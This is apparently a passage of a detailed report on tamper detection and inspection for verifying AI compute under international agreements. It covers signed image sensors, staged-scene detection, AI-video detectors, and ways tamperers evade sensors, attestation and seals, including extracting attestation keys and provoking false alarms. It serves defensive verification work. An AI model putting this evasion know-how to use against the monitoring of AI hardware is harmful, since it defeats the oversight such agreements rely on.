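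### Signing inside the image sensor

In the 2024 paper's remedy, developed at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, the sensor itself authenticates each image. Its key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF) made of the sensor's own pixels. Each pixel has a transistor with a slightly different voltage offset. The sensor compares 704 pairs of neighbouring pixels, gets one bit from each pair, and calculates the key from those bits.

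About 1.6% of the bits differ at each new start, so the receiving computer keeps an earlier record and uses error correction to find the current values. This correction can fix up to 7 wrong bits in each block of 32. The researchers calculated that key sharing would fail less than once in a million starts. In 132,000 measurements of single blocks, they never saw more than 4 wrong bits in a block, but they tested only one environment.

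MACs add little to the sensor's memory or the size of each image. Each MAC covers a whole image, but the researchers processed the pixels in groups of 57 as the sensor read them out, so the sensor needed only 576 bits of extra memory. Storing a whole image of 640 by 480 pixels in the sensor would have taken about 3 million bits. Each MAC takes up as much space as 52 pixels, or 0.017% of the image.

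In the test, the check passed for an untouched image and failed when the researchers altered a patch of it, for both patch sizes they tried. But they had not yet built the security circuits into the sensor, so a separate chip on the same board calculated the MAC, which left the link between the two unprotected. The receiving computer also holds the shared key, so a verifier couldn't leave that computer under the operator's control.

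The prototype doesn't prevent replay either. It calculates each MAC from the key and the pixels of one image, so an attacker could resend a recorded image and its MAC as long as the key stayed in use. Including an image counter and the verifier's challenge in the calculation would prevent this.

In September, Apple (2026) brought sensor signing to a mass-market product with Reference Image, an optional mode for still photographs on the iPhone 18 Pro. According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, each sensor has a private key generated during manufacturing, and the phone's security processor adds its own signature. Apple records which sensor belongs to which phone, so a genuine sensor moved to another device should fail the check. Signed timestamps from before and after the photograph give a range for when it was taken. The phone can work offline,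 but if it spends a week offline, that range grows to about a week.

A sensor's signature covers raw pixels, but people and review software usually work with a corrected and compressed picture. Apple therefore checks the raw data and produces the picture in its own cloud. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) argues that the cloud's attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that the software discards the image. In the paper's model of the system, two approved programs returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept enough data to reconstruct a small version of each. The paper doesn't claim that Apple does this, but an operator whose trade secrets are visible to the camera would have the same concern about a verifier's server.

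Keeping the raw data on site would avoid using the cloud but take a lot of storage. At 10 bits per pixel, a 5-megapixel camera taking one image per second produces 540 gigabytes a day, and 460 cameras produce about 250 terabytes a day. A cheaper option is to compress and sign the images inside a tamper-responsive camera, whose enclosure protects the link between the sensor and the processor.

Other sensors can use the same methods. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) puts a physical unclonable function (PUF) at the point where a sensor takes its measurement and combines it with timing checks. The researchers reported high detection accuracy in tests on a water-tank control system. Like a chip's signature, such a PUF could confirm which power sensor sent a reading, but it would not reveal a cable that bypasses the sensor.

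### Genuine recordings of a staged scene

Putting a photograph, a screen or a decoy rack in front of a camera's lens is the equivalent of using the bypass cable. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem with Apple's system, in which a user can photograph a screen and get a valid signature. To detect staging, the verifier has to compare the video with something else that happened in the room.

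The simplest comparison is between door records and video. If a seal records that a rack opened at 10:04 and the video shows it closed at that time, one of the records is wrong. This comparison requires the clocks to agree closely. If the software tolerates a difference of 30 seconds, it can't determine whether an eight-second event in one record is missing from the other or only has a different timestamp.

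Because people's bodies reflect Wi-Fi signals, Wi-Fi measurements can reveal movement that a false video hides. Lakshmanan and colleagues compared when a movement started and stopped, and how fast it repeated, in video and in Wi-Fi measurements. They detected up to 98.8% of replayed footage with a 0.1% false alarm rate. They tested this in a 4.9 by 2.6 m office, where four people waved an arm, thumped a table or clapped. The 0.1% rate can't be a simple count of false alarms, because one false alarm in the 252 genuine trials would be about 0.4%. The system can combine measurements from several movements before raising an alarm, which lowers the false alarm rate but delays the alarm.

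*Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to estimate people's poses from Wi-Fi signals. Its system, Secure-Pose, can therefore also detect software that adds or erases a person. It detected 99.2% of forged clips and wrongly flagged 1.8% of authentic ones. If each clip lasted five seconds, that would mean about 310 false alarms per camera per day.

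Both systems assume the Wi-Fi measurements are genuine. In a data hall, the receiver would need its own protected key and challenges, or the operator could replay the video and Wi-Fi records together. Metal racks and moving fans would also change the signals, and neither experiment included them.

The frequency of mains electricity drifts slightly around 50 or 60 Hz as supply and demand change. The drift is the same across the whole grid, and the operator of the AI hardware can't easily predict it. Many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, and a camera that reads its sensor row by row can record the flicker as faint bands. Software can then compare the drift in the video with an independent record of the grid's frequency.

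Flicker alone doesn't prove that a video is genuine; the drift in its frequency also has to match the grid's record for the claimed time. In *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, Wyton and Rehman (2026) examined 600 clips from six video generators and found flicker about as strong as in real footage. Classifying clips as real or generated by flicker strength gave an area under the curve of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

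Using the mains signal to check the claimed times of sound recordings gave a perfect area under the curve of 1.0 when the signal was usable, but only 38% of the 40 recordings had a usable signal. Over all 40, the area was 0.774. The video check wrongly flagged none of 91 genuine recordings, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%. Two AI recreations of one scene flickered at 60 Hz instead of the local 50 Hz.

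The method has trouble below about 20 images per second, so it wouldn't suit a surveillance camera that takes one image per second. The verifier could install a separate light sensor, but some lamps may flicker too little, and a backup power system may supply them at its own frequency. Mains frequency is also better at exposing old or generated footage than staged scenes, because a photograph held in front of the lens would be lit by the same lamps and flicker correctly.

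The verifier can instead put a challenge into the scene, much as the movable mirrors do with radio waves. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes LED lamps that switch between two mixtures of colours 15 times a second. People see steady white light, but a camera records the pattern, which can reveal that a video came from somewhere else. In a data hall, a small lamp on the rack would be better than one on the ceiling, because a photograph placed in front of the lens would hide the rack lamp but could still be lit by the ceiling lamp. If the rack lamp were randomly on or off in each image, a forger would have about a one in a million chance of guessing its state correctly in 20 images.

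But the blinking lamp must itself be secure. Lakshmanan and colleagues warned that sharing its secret pattern could create a new target for attackers. An operator might also copy the pattern onto a decoy rack as the lamp blinks, unless the verifier can detect the delay.

### Detectors of AI-generated video

If footage has no trustworthy signature, software can still check it for signs that an AI model generated it. Accuracy varies widely, especially on generators that were not in the training data. *EA-Swin* (2026), one of the more optimistic papers, reports 98.7% accuracy on generators included in training and 97.4% on others, while an older method scored about 51% on the included generators.

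Detectors have done worse in other tests. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tested general video classifiers on 11 generators that it groups as closed-source. Two of the classifiers averaged areas under the curve of 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. Wyton and Rehman cite a benchmark of six million clips on which the strongest detectors reached about 80% accuracy overall but fell to chance or below on unfamiliar generators.

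A detector can also do well on one unfamiliar source and badly on another. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 86% accurate on a generator it had not been trained on. In a separate collection, it scored 97% on one category of clips but 37% on clips that a model had made by animating still images. It also did poorly on recent generators such as Sora and Veo. The result on animated stills matters here because an operator would have a real photograph of the rack to animate.

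High scores on "unseen" generators can also be misleading. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) cautions that some of the held-out generators in its own test may belong to the same families as those used in training. *RobustSora* (2025) points out that major commercial generators add watermarks by default, so a detector may score well by recognising the watermark and then fail when someone removes it.

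Even the best of these detectors would produce too many false alarms for continuous surveillance. *EA-Swin* detected 96.5% of videos from unfamiliar generators. If its test contained equal numbers of real and generated videos, its accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 1.7%. At that rate, a day's footage from 460 cameras, checked in one-minute clips, would produce about 11,000 false alarms. These detectors also can't be expected to flag replayed footage, because it is real.

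When data are authenticated at capture, a verifier can check whether the holder of a particular key signed exactly those data in reply to a particular challenge. A more realistic fake is no more likely to pass this check. By contrast, a detector judges how closely a finished video resembles known fakes, so its accuracy can fall whenever a new generator appears. A verifier who relies on signatures must still guard against stolen keys, compromised sensors and staged scenes.

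A verifier that installs its own cameras can also treat every unsigned or late image as missing, without judging whether it looks real. It can't do this with footage from other people's cameras, such as a whistleblower's phone video of an undeclared data centre. A detector of AI-generated video may help with such footage, but a clip that passes could still come from a generator the detector wasn't built to recognise.

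## How tamperers adapt and how detectors can respond

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections come from attacks that researchers chose before they began measuring. A real tamperer can study the detector first and pick an attack it misses. For example, the better of Staat and colleagues' two radio systems detected needles at 97% or more of the holes they tested. A tamperer who knew which holes it misses and used only those would almost never be detected.

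None of the experiments in this section attacked a monitoring device on an AI chip, although one defeated attestation for NVIDIA GPUs.

### Testing against someone who knows the detector

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated a well-informed attack on their radio system. They assumed the attacker had built an exact replica of the protected computer and used it to measure how a needle changed the radio response. The attacker could then transmit a signal that cancelled the change.

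In the simulation, an attacker who knew the setting of the reflecting panel inside the case could transmit a cancelling signal that reduced the readings almost to the level of ordinary variation, so the attack worked. An attacker who didn't know the setting had to transmit a signal averaged over many settings, and the system then missed fewer than 10% of needles at the frequencies where the panel had the most effect. The simulation made the attack easier in one respect, because it put the cancelling signal directly into the receiver. A real attacker would have to synchronise the signal and correct for its path through the case.

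*Trinetra.Q* (2026) applies the same principle to quantum computers. The researchers gave an imaginary attacker full knowledge of each detector, then searched for tampering that did real harm without raising an alarm. One detector monitored several error statistics at once. None of 60 attack strategies corrupted the results while keeping every statistic normal, because correcting one statistic disturbed another. This is encouraging, but a better search might still find a strategy that works.

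Another of its detectors used canaries, which are test cases hidden among the real work. It still caught an attacker who could recognise canaries with about 90% accuracy, but failed as the accuracy approached 99%. A verifier could use canaries on AI chips by requesting, at unpredictable times, a job whose power draw it already knows. An operator with a switchable bypass cable would then have to recognise the test job in time to disconnect the cable.

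Recording how much effort each evasion takes also helps. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) does this for software that finds encryption code by looking for a table of 128 stored numbers. Three easy disguises failed because they left at least 64 of the numbers recognisable. Transforming the stored numbers left only 8 recognisable and evaded detection, but it took substantial changes to the code. A tamper sensor's test report could similarly give the easiest attack that worked and what it required, as well as a detection rate.

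### Seven ways to adapt

Each of the tamperer's options has a countermeasure, but none of the countermeasures is free:

| Tamperer's response | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below the threshold | Add up small deviations over time and across devices | Slower alarms, an accurate independent meter |
| Shift the baseline slowly | Limit the total change from the original baseline | False alarms from ageing, or trusted recalibration |
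| Imitate maintenance | Inspect hardware before accepting a new baseline | Inspectors' time |
| Deceive the sensor | Add a different sensor, check that both work | Extra hardware and power |
| Exploit a model's errors | Use secret tests that keep changing | More baseline recordings, secrets to protect |
| Recruit insiders | Rotate staff, reward whistleblowers | Wages, slower work |
| Cause false alarms | Keep flagged hardware off until someone inspects it | Lost computing at honest sites |

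A tamperer who stays below the detection threshold gains little from each device, but the gains add up across a fleet. If the software reliably detects a 5% fall in a chip's reported power, an operator might hide 4% of every chip's power. In a fleet of 100,000, that equals the full power draw of 4,000 chips. Averaging readings across the fleet makes such a shift easier to detect. If each sensor has a random error of 2%, the average of 10,000 sensors has an error of 0.02%. But an error that all the sensors share doesn't average out, so the verifier also needs its own meter on the building's supply.

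It is hard to stop a tamperer from slowly shifting the baseline because normal ageing can also shift it a lot. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*, aged a reconfigurable chip for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage. The reading from one sensor, which measures the frequency of a small oscillator, drifted by 2.6%. The reading from another, which counts how far a signal travels along a chain of circuits in a fixed time, fell by 44%. The researchers recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed limits, but limits wide enough to allow a 44% fall would also let a tamperer shift the baseline a long way.

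In their experiment, 78% of that fall came in the first 100 hours. A manufacturer could therefore age each sensor before recording its baseline. If the researchers had done this, the remaining fall would have been about 15%. This aging would take factory time and use up some of the device's working life.

A tamperer who imitates maintenance relies on the verifier accepting any change in the hardware's appearance afterwards. The verifier could instead inspect each replacement. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have 14 replacements a day, which would take one inspector about a working day at half an hour each. An operator could overwhelm that inspector by scheduling a month's repairs for one morning, so the rules would also need to limit the number of repairs per day.

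An operator with a copy of a learned detector can search for the detector's mistakes without risking an alarm. Keeping the detector on the verifier's own computers makes this harder, but the operator may still learn something from which of its actions lead to inspections.

Insiders can help a tamperer defeat a detector without fooling it, for example by approving a false work order or giving away a key. But each insider might also expose the scheme. Petrie and Aarne point to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. They expect a company to confide in only a few trusted people, whereas a state might use hundreds. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme each year. The chance of exposure within a year is then 39% with 50 participants and 95% with 300. Severe punishment for leaks would lower these chances, while rewarding and protecting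 whistleblowers would raise them.

### False alarms on purpose

An operator can make a sensor unreliable without touching it. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set their threshold with the computer's fan off and a random panel setting. When they turned the fan on, the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 83%. Raising the threshold eliminated the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of needles instead of 24%. A tamperer who can provoke enough false alarms may therefore persuade the verifier to weaken the detector.

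The researchers used an automatic search to find a panel setting that made the radio response less sensitive to the fan, which worked better than raising the threshold. With this setting, the original threshold and the fan on, the system had a false alarm rate of 2.4% and missed 20% of needles.

Alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously when most are false, is a danger even if the threshold stays the same. In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 devices produced about 885 alarms a year, or 2.4 a day. If the operator caused ten times as many alarms and the inspectors could examine only five a day, about four in five would go unexamined.

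Keeping every flagged chip off until someone inspects it changes the operator's incentives. The backlog would grow by about 19 chips a day, leaving almost 7,000 idle after a year. An honest operator with faulty sensors would suffer the same loss, so this rule needs a low natural false alarm rate.

### Sensors that fail without an alarm

Recent adversarial tests have concentrated on sensors inside chips. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) attacked reconfigurable AMD chips. They stopped each chip's clock, the signal that sets the pace of its circuits, by manipulating its supply voltage. The chip's memory kept its contents, and they were able to read secret data from it. The chip had clock and voltage sensors that should have triggered erasure of the data, but the circuits that do the erasing had also stopped.

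Cetin and colleagues distinguish two failures. A sensor may not detect the attack in time, or it may detect the attack but be unable to complete the response. A test that checks only whether the alarm goes off will miss the second failure.

They also found that alarm software can miss a failed sensor. During their ageing experiment, the chip's built-in temperature sensor began to return the code for −273.15 °C, or absolute zero. They observed no alarm, possibly because the alarm was designed to react to high temperatures. They cite another experiment in which extreme cooling stopped an internal clock on a different chip. That chip's temperature and voltage readings stayed at their last values, which still looked plausible.

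Software can check for both problems by rejecting impossible readings and flagging any that stay exactly the same for too long. Engineers can also build sensors and erasing circuits that work without the clock, but temperature changes their timing. A small heater on the chip reduced this problem in the experiment that Cetin and colleagues cite, but it used extra power and circuitry.

Adding sensors doesn't necessarily eliminate gaps in detection. Cetin and colleagues spread 79 identical sensors across one chip and varied the temperature from 0 to 80 °C. Some sensors sped up as the chip got hotter and others slowed down, so a single temperature correction wouldn't work for all of them. A voltage disturbance can also affect one part of a chip but not a nearby sensor.

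### A cheap attack on attestation

The attack closest to AI hardware targets trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of server processors that attestation relies on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and used it to extract an attestation key. With the key, they could sign false statements about what the server was running. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU work without the protections it certified.

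Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system, as an operator normally does.

A quick repair is unlikely. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Machines in well-guarded data centres are safer because someone has to install the device, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes, but this doesn't help if the operator is the tamperer.

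### What happened to security seals

Security seals have a longer record of adversarial testing than any sensor for AI chips. Starting in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to open seals and close or replace them without leaving signs. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 unpowered seals it examined, using quick, low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia then reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 seals in a study that included electronic ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) counted 132 successful entries on those 94 seals.

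The team assessed another 198 seals for Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. By 2010, some of its work had moved to Argonne National Laboratory, where Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, summarised results for 244 designs. About 19% of them played a role in nuclear safeguards. The figures are for one person using low-tech methods:

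| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Across 393 attacks, a seal that cost a dollar more took, on average, only about a quarter of a second longer to attack.

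In a test at a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper detection experts examined packaging, some of which a college student had opened with low-tech methods. Their judgments were statistically no better than random guessing. Johnston and Warner concluded that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people.

Seals may still be useful despite these results. The team said that most of its attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures if inspectors knew what to look for and had hands-on training. It also didn't have to get past cameras or guards. Software that compares a seal with an earlier photograph might detect changes that a person misses, but it would need to be tested against equally skilled attackers.

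Johnston and Warner also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal stores evidence of tampering, which a tamperer can erase or hide. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret when someone installs it and deletes the secret when someone opens it, so the tamperer has no evidence to hide and would have to recreate the secret. Johnston and Warner acknowledged unsolved problems with battery life, false alarms, control of the secrets and ways of bypassing the sensors.

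### Who has the advantage

Those who expect attackers to win point out that a state can buy copies of a device and practise on them for years before touching a monitored one. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, argues that existing protections have limits when adversaries have unlimited time with the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that the isolated environments on today's processors weren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

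Petrie and Aarne, who proposed flexHEG, think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. A state that openly broke a treaty could assign thousands of experts to breaking into them. A state that helped design the enclosure might have hidden a weakness in it years earlier. Baker and colleagues are especially doubtful about verification features inside AI chips. They expect these to have irreparable flaws without a major effort, which might mean replacing millions of chips. They acknowledge, however, that existing features could prove secure enough.

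The opposing argument is that defeating one device isn't enough, because an operator who wants a large hidden training run has to alter thousands of devices and avoid detection on every one, possibly again after each repair or inspection. Ansari argues that laboratory attacks on individual chips don't scale. Petrie and Aarne partly agree. They think tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's chips would probably be hard to hide, even with imperfect seals. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether tampering can scale to thousands of devices than about whether it can defeat one.

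A simple model shows what matters. Tampering with n devices pays if

n·v > F + n·c + L·P(n)

where v is the value of one unmonitored device, F the cost of developing the attack, c the marginal cost of altering each device, L the loss if the verifier finds out, and P(n) the chance that it does. A state can afford a large F, especially if it spreads the cost over many devices. But c and the added risk of detection apply to every device.

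If tampering with each device independently carries a 0.1% risk of detection, the risk of being detected at least once is 1% for 10 devices, 63% for 1,000, and almost 100% for 10,000.

But the risks of detection may not be independent across devices. If inspectors' instruments can't detect an alteration on one device, they probably can't detect it on the next. If there is a 90% chance that the method leaves no trace the inspectors can find, the total risk never exceeds 10%, however many devices the operator alters. A verifier can reduce this advantage by introducing new tests over time, so that a device altered today has to pass tests the tamperer hasn't seen.

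The evidence on marginal cost covers only a few kinds of attack:

| Attack | Work per device | Work for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a median seal | 43 seconds | 119 hours, with one seal per chip |
| Extracting keys from server memory | About 3 minutes per server | 63 hours, with eight chips per server |
| Reusing one stolen key | Almost none | Almost none |
| Altering a chip in a laboratory | One day, if O'Gara and colleagues' example is right | 27 years for one laboratory |
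| Defeating the best current enclosures | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two rows assume skilled attackers and leave out preparation, access and the risk of being caught. A hundred laboratories could finish the 27 years of work in 100 days, but they would employ many more people who might reveal it.

The stolen key is the most worrying case because it removes the need to touch each device. Chuang and colleagues say some users now accept keys only from specific processors they know are in secure places. If a verifier also required each server to use its own registered key, an operator would have to extract a key from every server it wanted to misrepresent, which would restore some of the work that a single stolen key avoids.

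Petrie and Aarne say that the marginal cost of defeating the best enclosures is difficult to estimate, but an estimate would do more to settle the dispute than another demonstration on a single device. An adversarial test could provide one by having a team open 50 identical enclosures and recording the time and money spent on each and the traces left.

### Secret and open designs

Makers of secure hardware usually keep their designs secret. A tamperer who doesn't know where the sensors are can't easily avoid them, and may have to ruin several devices while learning how they work. But secrecy also leaves outsiders with little evidence about how well the protections perform. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues observe that detailed descriptions of real anti-tamper measures, and of attacks on them, are scarce.

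Secrecy is a further problem in a treaty because a state is unlikely to install a rival's sealed device in its data centres if it can't check the device for surveillance equipment or a remote off switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore calls for devices that are fully open source and auditable, and that also resist tampering by states. Openness also has risks, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders.

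Cryptographers usually publish a system's design and keep only a key secret. In radio sensing, the secret settings of the reflecting panel serve as the key. If a setting leaks, the verifier can switch to another one that it has already recorded. A leaked design would make every device that uses it easier to attack, and replacing the hardware could take years. The design probably wouldn't stay secret for long, because many engineers, technicians and inspectors would need to know it.

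Some secrecy could still be useful even if the design is open. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco discuss "traps", or covert seals, in *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection* and classify them by what the adversary knows about them. The parties to an agreement could approve a type of extra sensor in advance and let inspectors secretly choose which racks get one. Each party could then audit the design without knowing where every sensor was. The inspectors would also have to keep their choice secret during installation, which is difficult in a building the operator controls.

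### Help from AI systems

Machine learning already helps defenders with narrow tasks, such as comparing worn tags with their original patterns and finding relevant events in nuclear surveillance footage. These tools detect signs of tampering but don't design better enclosures or predict new attacks.

Human specialists devised the attack methods described above. The experiments didn't compare teams with and without AI assistance, so they don't measure how much it would help. In the model, an AI system that could analyse firmware or plan experiments might reduce F, the cost of developing an attack. It would do less to reduce c where someone still has to open each server by hand. It could also help defenders find the same weaknesses before they deploy a device.

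In a useful experiment, researchers would give two equally skilled teams copies of the same unfamiliar enclosure and let only one team use an AI system. They would record how long each team took to open the first copy undetected, and then each later copy.

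## Inspection after an alarm, random sampling and the protection of secrets

An alarm gives the verifier a reason to investigate but doesn't establish what happened, and when tampering is rare, most alarms are false. Inspectors also need to check hardware that hasn't raised an alarm, because a tamperer who defeats the detectors won't trigger one. The inspection designs in this section are proposals, and none of the papers describing them reports a trial of a complete system in an AI data centre.

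### From an alarm to a decision

The review software has flagged the clip of the technician who touched the grey box for eight seconds, and the box's power reading fell by a tenth at the same moment.

The verifier should first make sure that the data survive. The operator stores the images on its site, but the verifier already has their hashes. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes the same arrangement for records of network traffic. An operator who can't produce data that match an earlier hash fails the check outright. Deleting a clip would then be no better for the operator than handing over an incriminating one, so the verifier can leave storage to the operator. The rules must set how long the operator keeps all the data.

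The verifier can check the maintenance records from its own office, because the operator submitted the work order before the work began. Here the order covers the new server but not the box. Other sensors may narrow down the cause. If a second meter that the verifier installed on the rack's supply shows no change in power, the reading from the box is wrong. But a failed sensor would look the same as a bypass cable, so someone has to examine the box.

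Inspectors have to arrive soon after the alarm. Baker explains that the IAEA's strengthened agreements give inspectors access to declared sites with two hours' notice, down from 24. Even two hours is enough time to remove a cable that took eight seconds to fit, so a camera has to watch the box until the inspectors arrive. A video call would be faster than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that remote video inspections are easier to stage or to fake with AI. Inspectors from both sides should open the box together, because someone working alone could plant or remove a cable.

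The agreement should also make such visits routine. According to Baker, officials rarely made special inspections under the IAEA's older agreements because they thought them appropriate only when they already had credible evidence of a violation.

Next, the operator gets a chance to explain. This helps the verifier because a false explanation may contradict other records. Baker gives the example of Syria, which said that some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed it for acid filtration. The verifier should therefore ask for an explanation before revealing everything it knows.

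Someone then has to decide whether a fault or tampering caused the alarm, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A mismatch can come from deliberate evasion, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Operators have less to fear from detection if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The working paper does not specify the details of that procedure.

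Neither the operator nor the verifier is impartial, so a panel with a neutral member could decide whether tampering occurred. The parties also need a rule on whether the hardware may run until then. If it has to stay off, inspectors or approved devices could continually confirm that it is off, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes.

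Some alarms will remain unexplained, but their number may still be informative. If a site averages two unexplained alarms a month, eight or more in one month would happen by chance about once in 900 months. This assumes that the alarms are independent, which they aren't if one faulty part causes several.

### How many chips to inspect

Random inspections look for tampering that no detector has noticed. Let f be the share of chips that the operator has altered and s the chance that an inspector recognises an altered chip. A randomly chosen chip then has a probability of f × s of revealing the tampering, and a probability of 1 − fs of revealing nothing. If the inspector checks n chips and the results are independent, the chance that all of them reveal nothing is (1 − fs)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

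P = 1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, P is about 95% if inspectors recognise every altered chip (s = 1) and about 91% if they recognise 80% of them (s = 0.8).

| Share altered | Chips inspected | Chance of detection, s = 1 | Chance of detection, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 55% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 91% |

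Inspecting 300 chips works about as well for a fleet of a million as for one of 10,000, provided the operator has altered the same share of the chips, because the formula doesn't include fleet size. But an operator may need only a fixed number of altered chips, which is a smaller share of a larger fleet. If 1,000 are enough, they are 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but 0.1% of a fleet of a million, so the larger fleet needs ten times as many inspections for the same chance of finding one.

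Random sampling is unlikely to catch a tamperer who needs only one chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that stealing a powerful AI model may require compromising only a single device. A random sample of 300 chips out of 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of including that one.

The formula also assumes that the chips are selected at random. The operator would avoid the altered chips if it made the selection, and a verifier given that choice might pick the racks it wanted to spy on. The two can choose together without trusting each other. Each first sends the other a hash of a secret number, which commits it to that number. Both then reveal their numbers, and software combines them to select the chips.

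A second assumption is that inspectors have a separate chance of recognising each altered chip. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the operator's method leaves no trace the inspectors can find, and that otherwise they recognise every altered chip. The average value of s is still 0.8, but 300 inspections now succeed only 76% of the time, and more inspections cannot raise this above 80%. Using several different tests on each chip would help more than inspecting more chips.

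The formula also fails when the operator hides altered chips, because inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. If the operator moves half of the altered chips to an undeclared room, the altered share of the remaining chips falls from 1% to about 0.5%, and the chance of detection with 300 inspections falls from 95% to 78%. If the operator moves all of the altered chips, the chance is zero. Swapping an altered chip for a clean one after the inspector has asked for it also lowers the chance of detection.

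Baker's plan includes several measures against this. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, ask for chips by their unique identifiers, and check what leaves a building or an uninspected room during the visit. They would compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms. Sites would also have to hold chips for a minimum period, so that an operator couldn't always claim to have just shipped the chip an inspector requested.

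*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds power accounting, which compares a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. A thousand hidden chips would add about 1% to the electricity use of a site with 100,000. Changes in workload could hide an increase that small, so power accounting works better against larger violations.

Inspectors can sample at the factory too. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, including checking whether the device disables itself when someone tampers with it. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. They also suggest distributing devices to customers at random, so an attacker couldn't just buy the compromised batch.

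### What the inspections would cost

Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 AI chips a year worldwide to have a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. The estimate assumes that such a violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world has 2.5 billion chips that could be used for one, a deliberately high figure. For comparison, Baker put the IAEA's workload at about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, the latter based on an assumed 250 items at each of 560 facilities.

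These estimates assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine (s = 1). If they recognised only 80%, they would have to examine a quarter more chips. The estimates also assume that inspectors have a year to catch the violation. For a 90% chance of catching it each month, the number of chips would rise twelvefold, to between about 700,000 and 7 million.

A second estimate covers lost work. Baker assumed that a violation requires 10,000 chips, that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, and that AI chips produce the entire output of the world economy. The last assumption deliberately exaggerates the cost. Inspections would then cost 0.006% of world output. The corresponding figure for nuclear energy is 0.002% if inspections stop each plant for two days a year.

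By these measures, inspecting AI chips would be at most a few times as burdensome as inspecting nuclear facilities. But the estimates leave out the cost of developing and installing the devices that inspectors would check, and they assume that inspectors can verify chip factories' output without interrupting it.

At a single site with 100,000 chips, 300 inspections at half an hour each would take 150 hours, or about two days for ten inspectors. If each inspection put 100 chips out of use for a day, the site would lose 0.08% of its annual capacity.

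### Four designs compared

Inspections are the core of Baker's design, while the other three also try to make the hardware or the building produce trustworthy evidence:

| Design | Source of evidence | What tamper detection has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's inspections | Random samples of chips, cameras, informants | Let inspectors recognise an altered chip |
| flexHEG | A processor sealed in with each AI chip | Reveal an opened enclosure or disable the chip |
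| Aarne's verifiable data centre | Signed statements from devices, cameras, access records | Protect the cameras and show who reached the hardware |
| Cankaya's network taps | Hashes of the traffic to and from groups of chips | Find altered cables and unauthorised equipment |

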